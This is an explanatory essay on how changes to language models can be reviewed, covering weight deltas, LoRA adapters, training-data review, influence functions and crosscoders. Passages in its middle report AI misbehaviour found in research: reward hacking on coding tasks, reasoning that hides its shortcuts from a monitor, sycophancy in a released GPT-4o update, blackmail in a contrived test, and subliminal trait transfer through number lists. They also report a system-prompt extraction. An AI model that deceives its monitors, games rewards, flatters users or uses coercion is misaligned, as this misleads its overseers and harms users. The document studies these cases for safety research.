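Creation functions are optional, and people often leave out such information when they share models publicly. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Only 15.6 percent of the releases included information about the training data. Version numbers also gave little information about what had changed. Major versions had more changes than minor ones, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly.

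In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) studied commits to 380,000 models on Hugging Face, using data from November 2023. They counted about 225,000 edits to description pages, 185,000 to the main configuration file and 138,000 to the most common type of weight file. They also compared successive releases of 27 models in detail and found that the changes were mostly to the values of the weights rather than the structure of the network.

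Researchers used a language model to sort more than 200,000 commits by purpose. They gave it each commit's title, message and the names of the edited files, but included the changed entries only for configuration files. When a commit added new weights, the model therefore had to rely on the file name and the author's title and message. A human reviewer on Hugging Face has to rely on much the same information.

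### Do most weights stay the same?

A shorter list of changed weights might be easier to review. The Shallow Review survey's claim that most parameters don't change is wrong for fine-tuning on example texts, which is what the shop did, but it is often true of the files saved after reinforcement learning.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. They counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that a fixed tolerance can miscount, because the values the file format can store are further apart for large weights than for small ones. They repeated the count on a partly newer set of models, with a tolerance that depends on the size of the weight.

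| | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after training on example texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in a single training step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent looked the same afterward. Much of this difference comes from rounding. The training program keeps a precise copy of every weight but runs the model on a copy rounded to BF16, a 16-bit number format. In BF16, a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight disappears.

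For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and each step usually changes a weight by about that much, so the weight needs about 26 steps in the same direction before the rounded copy changes. The number of changed weights therefore depends heavily on the format. In one model with 30 billion weights, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that an update changed 2.4 percent of the values in FP16, a finer 16-bit format, and 0.07 percent in the 8-bit format FP8.

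The changes also cluster in certain places, which rounding alone doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had made from the same base model, using different data and different reinforcement learning methods. In the layer they examined most closely, for any two of the models, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that had changed in either had changed in both, against 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. Where weights change thus depends partly on the base model and only weakly on what the training taught. When they rotated the base model's weights in a way that left its behaviour the same and then trained it, the overlap disappeared. A cluster of changes in a delta may therefore be a side effect of how the base model happens to store its weights.

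The changes are also hard to summarise. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread across nearly all the weight matrices. The update to almost every matrix was close to full rank, so a small number of patterns can't reproduce it exactly, though the strongest one can be enough to isolate an implanted behaviour. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) partly differs on location, reporting that most updates fall in the middle layers. It also reports that more weights change as training goes on, so a long run leaves more to read. In the sparsest case that Zhu and colleagues list, 91.7 percent of a model's 30 billion weights stayed the same, but about 2.5 billion still changed.

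### Thirteen numbers

Developers can also force a change to be small. A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + AB

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W. But adding AB to W generally changes all 16.8 million entries. The individual numbers in A and B are also partly arbitrary, since doubling every number in A and halving every number in B gives the same product.

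An adapter of rank 1 is easier to interpret. For each matrix, B picks out a single direction in the incoming activations, and A sets what the layer adds to its output when that direction is active. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter on 1,000 worked solutions by a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. The base model had 32 billion weights. The adapter had less than 0.03 percent as many, but it achieved 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from training all the weights.

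The adapter had 448 of these directions. Ward and colleagues interpreted each one as researchers interpret latents, from the passages on which it was most active. A language model wrote the descriptions and rated 22 percent of the directions as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the adapted model's ordinary neurons. One direction was active on the word "Wait", with which reasoning models often interrupt themselves. When a sparse autoencoder was trained on all 448 directions together, 62 percent of its latents were rated as having one clear meaning. However, steering the model with the original directions gave inconclusive results, and visible effects often required more than 50 times their normal strength. The descriptions also came from the model's activations on particular texts, not directly from the numbers in the adapter, although some researchers are now training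 AI systems to describe changes from those numbers.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, for a model with 7.6 billion weights. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random matrix, and many layers share the same numbers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76 to 91 percent, but elsewhere the paper reports 88.2 percent for the model before this training, so the gain may be much smaller. Across six maths benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent when all the weights were trained. The method works much less well when the model learns from example solutions, and the experiments cover only maths.

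Anyone can read 13 numbers in a few seconds. Ana's change to the refund limit was about as short, but her number was next to the name `AUTO_LIMIT`, and the rest of the program showed where the limit applied. The 13 numbers have no such context, because the matrices they scale are random. Morris and colleagues can only suggest an explanation of what their numbers do, which is that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer answers.

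## Can reviewing the training data and code replace reading the weights?

Someone who accepts that a weight delta is unreadable could argue for reviewing the training data, training code and settings instead. These are all text, and together they produce the weights. Programmers already review software this way. They read source code, and hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces from it.

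### Training inputs as source code

The inputs to the shop's fine-tuning run were the old checkpoint, the two thousand sample conversations, the training script, and settings such as the learning rate and the random seed (a number that determines the order of the examples, among other things). Everything except the checkpoint is text. If Ana kept that text in Git, a diff would show Ben that a colleague had added 40 conversations about discount codes, and he could read them and object. MGit already takes this approach with its creation functions, which rebuild a model from its parent.

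Reviewing the training data and code would catch some faults, such as a sample conversation in which the assistant pays out 2,000 dollars. There is also evidence that developers can control what a model learns by changing its data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical abilities out of language models by filtering the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The filter was highly effective, needed little compute, and worked better on larger models. Removing single tokens preserved more of the models' other abilities than removing whole documents did.

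Training is often less repeatable than compilation. Malka's proposed check on xz relies on a compiler turning the same source into the same bytes every time, but training on the same data with the same code often produces different weights. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 when added from the left, since each 4 would be rounded away, but to 1,010 if the two 4s were added first. After such a difference, each later training step starts from slightly different weights. Developers can prevent much of this by fixing the random seed and the order of operations, though this usually slows training. Plenty of ordinary software doesn't build identically twice either. But if two training runs on the same data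 produce models that behave differently, a reviewer can't find the reason in the data.

The size of the training data is another problem. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied OLMo 1B, a small open model trained on three trillion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 17,000 years to read it all. AI systems could read it far sooner, but someone would have to tell them what to look for.

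In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its training text during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make highly rated responses more likely. Before training, a reviewer can read the prompts and the rating rules but not the responses.

The most serious difference is that training has no equivalent of a language definition. The definition of a programming language fixes what `AUTO_LIMIT = 200` does, so Ben can work out from the source how the program should behave. If the compiled program does something else, the compiler has a bug. But no definition fixes what a model should learn from two thousand conversations. Suppose every sample customer who asked for more than 100 dollars happened to be polite. The model might learn to pay refunds of up to 200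 dollars, or to pay them only to polite customers. Both rules fit the data, and learning either one wouldn't be a bug in the training program. Ben can only guess which rule the model will learn, and developers with far more experience have guessed wrong.

### Insecure code and lists of numbers

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began giving toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

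The model did not become toxic when its training examples contained secure code, or when they presented insecure code as educational. A reviewer would have found security flaws in both the educational dataset and the insecure dataset without that framing. To predict which one would make a model toxic, the reviewer would have had to guess that the code's stated purpose mattered more than the code itself.

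The effect is also hard to predict, even for people who know about it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found strong and consistent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Black and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs.

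The insecure code at least had something visibly wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a case where the data looks harmless, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
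2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although no list mentions an animal. The same procedure works for several other animals, but Nief and colleagues found that whether it works depends heavily on details of the training. They mostly used LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate rose to 20.8 percent with a rank-8 adapter and 50.4 percent at rank 32, but was only 22.0 percent at rank 256. When they trained all the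 weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared.

The system prompt mattered even more. During fine-tuning, the usual prompt identified the student as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the rank-8 student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT instead, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent when they asked the same questions under the Qwen prompt. A developer who tested the student only under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that training on the numbers had no effect.

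Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA, which is reassuring for developers who train all the weights. But many developers train LoRA adapters instead because they are much cheaper. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish. In either case, Ben could read all 10,000 lists and find nothing to object to. He would learn more from a record of the model and prompt used to write them.

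### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI knew every input to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025. Its developers had worked in small steps, much as Google's review guide recommends for code. They tested several candidate changes separately, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial on its own, and the developers then combined them in one model.

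One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company published this explanation a week after the release, calling it an early assessment and saying that each change "may have played a part".

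Software commits can also be harmless individually but harmful together, but a programmer can quickly build and test the program with any selection of them. To test a model this way, OpenAI would have to repeat the later training for each selection of changes. There were more than three changes, and even three would give eight selections.

The review before release consisted of tests on the finished model. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

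Undoing the update was simple by comparison. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements.

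The system prompt was the one part of the change that outsiders could compare line by line. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its prompt before the rollback, and then compared it with the later prompt to look for the cause. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of a software outage, although engineers writing a software postmortem can usually identify the commit responsible.

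### A penalty in the wrong place

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

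Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was kept out of view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

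Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote about shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is meant to prevent this.

The case partly supports reviewing inputs. The mistake was in the training setup, where a careful reviewer might have found it, just as they might find a bug in any other program. But the reviewer would have needed to know what such a penalty does to a model, because the setup doesn't show that.

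### Influence functions as a blame command

If the shop's new model is rude about lost parcels, Ana may want to know which of the two thousand conversations taught it to be. One way to define the answer is to remove a conversation, repeat the training without it, and see how much the model's behaviour changes. She would need two thousand training runs to do this for every conversation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this is usually unaffordable, and that influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula:

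I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to be explained. ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) are the gradients of the loss on each, computed with the final weights. Without the H⁻¹ in the middle, the formula is just the dot product of the two gradients, which the two-weight model can illustrate. The training example (2, 1) had the gradient (−1, −0.5). The gradient for the input (1, −1), also with a target of 2, was (−0.5, 0.5), so the dot product is:

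(−1) × (−0.5) + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25

The result is positive, so training on the first example reduces the loss on the second. Multiplying it by the learning rate of 0.1 gives a predicted reduction of 0.025. The earlier training step reduced this loss by 0.024.

H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss in each weight changes as each other weight changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data. It reduces an example's influence where many other examples constrain the weights in the same way, because removing one of them makes little difference. For a model with eight billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers either leave it out or approximate it. One approximation, K-FAC, replaces each layer's part of H with a product of two much smaller tables.

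The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where any small change to the weights increases the loss. Developers of language models rarely train for that long. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. Even the true effect of leaving out one example is hard to measure, because it varies randomly from one retraining run to the next.

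To find out whether the method works anyway, the researchers trained pairs of small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair learned from all the texts, and the other learned from the same texts without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or stated a certain fact. The researchers kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they had good reason to think that the missing sentences were responsible for the difference. They then checked how many of the ten sentences that the method ranked as most influential were among those removed.

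The result depended on what the model had learned. For constructions such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences were among those removed. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 percent, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent. Many of the other sentences were still relevant, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may also help a model learn to use "himself". But for the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the top ten sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned both Paris and France, and 66 percent mentioned only one of them.

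Tracing a fact to its training documents is also harder when many documents contain it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When a single document contained the fact, the method TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents contained it, TRAK found less than 10 percent of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent.

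Yu and colleagues traced the failure partly to the loss. The gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability p contains the factor 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the word that carries it with probability 0.99, this factor is 0.01, so that word contributes very little to the gradient. The usual methods then average over the whole document, which dilutes the signal further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens, and recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one test, a plain comparison of gradients went from finding 1 percent of the right documents to finding all of them. These tests used invented facts in short documents, but removing the factor also helped on an existing benchmark that checks attribution by retraining.

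Outside such tests, influence estimates have a mixed record. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing training examples or changing their weight. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computing time. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs, and the retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700. Git's blame command takes seconds and needs no checking, because Git recorded the answer when the programmer made the change.

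### Removing the suspects and training again

A method based on activations has passed a retraining test on OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, noticed that the model refuses harmful requests but complies about 7 percent of the time if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The previous checkpoint almost never complied.

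Between the two checkpoints, AllenAI had trained the model on 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri compared each pair with the change in the model's behaviour. They took prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, fed both checkpoints' responses to the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted the average activations for one checkpoint's responses from those for the other's, which gave a direction for the change. They did the same with the better and worse responses in every training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the direction for the change.

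In some of the highest-ranked pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused. AllenAI had collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them, with no person choosing the pairs. Some of the grades were wrong. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeated the training, which reduced harmful responses by 63 percent. Swapping the marks on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78 percent.

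Anyone who read one of the faulty pairs could have seen what was wrong with it. But when Xiao and Aranguri had a language model read and rank all the pairs, its ranking worked less well than the one from activations and cost about $500 instead of $30. Removing the 30,000 pairs identified by the better ranking, 8 percent of the data, still left more than a third of the harmful responses. Xiao and Aranguri also needed the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints. According to them, OLMo is the only recent, competitive family of open models for which all of these are public.

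Sometimes removing the responsible data has almost no effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the source of two odd traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it tends to resort to blackmail in one contrived test. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a newer AllenAI model. The fine-tuned model acquired both traits when a larger Gemini model had written the responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo 3's own data.

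The team then swapped responses for selected prompts only. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's to the rest was enough to make the student doubt the year, while using Olmo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed the trait. Swapping responses to the 540 prompts on which a model played a role had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's responses to all the others, both traits remained almost as strong.

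The team isn't sure why. Perhaps Gemini's other responses suggest the same character in milder form, and the model infers the rest. The blackmail result is also less certain, because Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it lacks the ability. Still, the finding shows a weakness in influence functions, which define the influence of data by the effect of removing it. Removing the 734 responses has almost no effect, although replacing them makes the trait go away. The finding may also explain why Rathi and Radford had more success with medicine. A model can't easily work out medical facts from unrelated text, but it may be able to infer a disposition from almost anything the same author wrote.

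### Bisecting a training run

A developer who can't identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour may still be able to find out when it appeared, most coarsely by comparing whole stages of training. Google DeepMind took two Gemini models after pretraining, fine-tuned them on example responses only, and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other stages. The two sets of models scored very similarly on tests of cheating, unsafe answers and excessive refusals. So for Gemini, most of these traits come from pretraining and the example responses. The team had expected otherwise, and warns that the result may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

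Within a stage, a binary search over saved checkpoints requires a test that reliably separates good versions from bad, but many trained behaviours develop gradually. When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, doubts about the year increased smoothly with Gemini's share. In such a case, which checkpoint counts as the first bad one depends mostly on where the developer drew the line between good and bad.

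A test also finds only the behaviour it measures. Bayazit and colleagues therefore examined the internals of checkpoints from three models with about a billion weights each. In one of them, Pythia-1B, accuracy on a test of grammatical agreement (such as choosing "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks") rose from about 50 percent after 128 million tokens of training to more than 90 percent after 4 billion. They took checkpoints from before, during and after changes like this and trained crosscoders on them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of latents for several checkpoints at once.

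For each latent and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect, IE, which is how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if the latent were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

share of checkpoint c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

A share near 1 means that the latent matters for the task at that checkpoint and hardly at all at the other two. Some of the results for Pythia-1B were:

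| What the latent responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on particular word pieces, and later it used more general grammatical categories. Its accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but new latents kept appearing, and a binary search based on accuracy would have missed them.

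This method comes closer to a commit history than anything else in this area, but its checkpoints are far apart. The latent for plural nouns appeared between the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and the method doesn't show which of those 3 billion tokens of text produced it. Bayazit and colleagues also had to choose the checkpoints in advance, studied only a middle layer, and named the latents by judgement. They estimated effect sizes from gradients, and these estimates usually, but not always, match the effect of switching a latent off. The method takes only about 12 hours on one graphics processor for three checkpoints of a small model, but they expect difficulties with models above 7 billion weights.

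### How attributable is a trained behaviour?

A developer that has kept its data, code and checkpoints can often trace a behaviour to a stage of training, and sometimes to a kind of data, if it can afford to retrain. It can rarely identify the example responsible. For traits like Gemini's doubts about the year, there may be no single responsible example, because many different parts of the data would each have been enough to produce the trait. Outsiders can usually do much less, because few published models come with any information about their training data.

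All of these methods also start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Xiao and Aranguri come closest to an exception. They found OLMo 2's weakness by grouping prompts and training pairs with similar directions, without deciding beforehand what to look for. But they still had to compare the model before and after training, and they could not have learned from the training data alone how often the model complied.

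## How does a crosscoder find what differs between two models?

A crosscoder has one dictionary of latents for both models, and a reviewer checks which latents only one model uses. Unlike influence functions, it can list differences that nobody has noticed.

### One dictionary for two models

The shop would begin with a large collection of text, such as web pages and customer conversations, and run both the old and the new model on all of it. For every token, a program saves the activations from the same layer of each model, usually one in the middle. This gives two lists of numbers per token, x_old and x_new. The crosscoder encodes both lists into a single list of latent strengths, z:

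z = ReLU(E_old x_old + E_new x_new + b)

The encoder matrices E_old and E_new turn each model's activations into a score for every latent. The formula adds the two scores and an offset b, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Each latent therefore has a single strength per token, shared by both models.

The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations from z with a separate decoder:

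x̂_old = D_old z + c_old

x̂_new = D_new z + c_new

Each latent has one column in D_old and one in D_new. These columns are the directions it adds to the old and new models' activations, and they can differ in angle and in length. The offsets c_old and c_new don't depend on the text. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce this loss, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖x_old − x̂_old‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ Σ_i z_i (‖d_i,old‖ + ‖d_i,new‖)

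The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the strength of each latent i by the combined length, or norm, of its two directions. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents for every token. The penalty includes the lengths because the crosscoder could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction to get the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

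If a latent doesn't help reconstruct the old model's activations, any length in its decoder vector for the old model adds to the loss, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. A reviewer finds differences between the models by comparing the lengths of each latent's old-model and new-model decoder vectors.

Suppose one latent is strongest where an assistant grants a refund, and its directions have a length of 0.1 in the old model and 1.9 in the new one. On a token where its strength is 3, it adds 0.3 to the old model's activations and 5.7 to the new model's. Minder and colleagues turn the two lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

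½ × ((1.9 − 0.1) / 1.9 + 1) = 0.97

A score of 0.5 means equal lengths. They call a latent shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to the old model at 0.1 or below, and exclusive to the new model at 0.9 or above, where this latent falls. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues instead divide one length by the sum of the two, which gives 1.9 / 2.0 = 0.95. They call a latent exclusive only if it scores above 0.95, so this one would narrowly miss.

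The penalty adds the two lengths because the sum pushes small lengths to zero, which separates exclusive latents from shared ones. With lengths of 0.1 and 1.9, shrinking the 0.1 to zero reduces the sum by 5 percent, from 2.0 to 1.9. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, its length would be √(0.1² + 1.9²) = 1.903, and the same change would reduce it by less than 0.2 percent. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, the single-vector version doesn't produce exclusive latents at all.

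### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

When Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, they trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so a reviewer would have at most 10,000 to read instead of a million.

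Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For instance, several found only in the base model represented human-assistant conversations that went against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues said they had cherry-picked their examples and that most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

They also compared each shared latent's direction in the two models. Nearly all pointed the same way, but for a few thousand the two directions were unrelated or partly opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but didn't investigate further. A reviewer who compared only lengths would have counted these latents as unchanged.

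### How the penalty makes an old concept look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when both models have it.

They call the more direct one complete shrinkage. Suppose the refund latent always has a strength of 1, and an exact reconstruction would need a length of 0.7 in the old model and 2.5 in the new one. With λ set to 1.2, a length of d in the old model adds this much to the loss:

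(0.7 − d)² + 1.2d

At the old model's exact length, 0.7, the loss is 0.84. The loss is lowest at a length of 0.1, where an error of 0.36 plus a penalty of 0.12 gives 0.48. The penalty also takes 0.6 off the new model's length, leaving 1.9. The old model used the concept 28 percent as strongly as the new one, but these shortened lengths gave the latent its score of 0.97, which made it look as if the old model hardly used the concept. If the old model's exact length had been 0.6 or less, training would have shrunk it to zero.

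The other artefact, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent refunds with a direction of length 1. A single shared latent with a strength of 1 has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1). The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with length 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and the other with the reverse. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty, λ × (1 + 0) + λ × (0 + 1). The training loss therefore doesn't favour the shared latent, but the split version looks to a reviewer like one concept lost and another gained.

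Splitting can even use fewer latents. For example, both models might represent refunds when a customer returns a coat, but only the old one does so for tax refunds and only the new one for discount codes. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the common case and one for each exception. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, can cover the same texts for the same penalty, which leaves room in the dictionary for another latent.

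In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind. Each pair had one latent exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model, and their directions were nearly the same. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. The models therefore do differ in when they use these concepts, though not in which concepts they have.

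### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each latent labelled as exclusive to the chat model, they find the multiple β of its chat direction that best accounts for some target y, by minimising this sum over tokens t:

Σ_t ‖β z(t) d_chat − y(t)‖²

The test for shrinkage uses as its target whatever the other latents leave unexplained in a model's activations. It divides β for the base model by β for the chat model. For the refund latent, β is 0.7 / 1.9 = 0.37 in the base model and 2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32 in the chat model, which gives a ratio of 0.28. This is above the limit of 0.2, so the test would reject the label. The test for decoupling uses the reconstructed activations as its target and has a limit of 0.5. A ratio above that limit suggests that other latents already supply the concept in the base model.

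Most of the 3,176 latents that the Gemma crosscoder had labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed at least one test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in a Gemma crosscoder that another group trained.

The remedy, a method called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's strength by its combined length, keeps the n × k highest results, and sets the rest to zero. With k at 100, a token has 100 active latents on average, though some tokens have more. The loss no longer penalizes length, so it no longer pushes training to cut 0.7 to 0.1. A split pair also counts as two latents toward the limit, where a shared latent would count as one.

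The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled far fewer latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of those passed both tests. To see whether the latents affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected ones to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

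They did this with the 3,176 latents that scored highest for exclusivity in each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK version, the higher-scoring half closed 50 percent of the gap over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6 percent. In the original version, the lower-scoring half did slightly better than the higher-scoring half, so a reviewer who started with the highest-scoring latents would have begun with the slightly less useful half.

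The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another showed the opposite pattern. A third responded to false statements by the user. A reviewer could learn from these latents that chat training had given refusal several separate triggers. About 40 percent of the exclusive latents were mostly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on these markers alone brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as the best half of the latents did. This suggests that much of what chat training changed is concentrated at these markers.

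Much of the difference was still missing from the dictionary. All the latents together closed 78 percent of the gap over tokens 2 to 10 but only 59 percent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstructed part. The crosscoder also can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an existing one active on different texts. Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests that fine-tuning commonly makes existing concepts active on different texts.

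### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, investigated why so many exclusive latents made no sense. In their crosscoders, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated texts. The researchers suggest that latents compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary.

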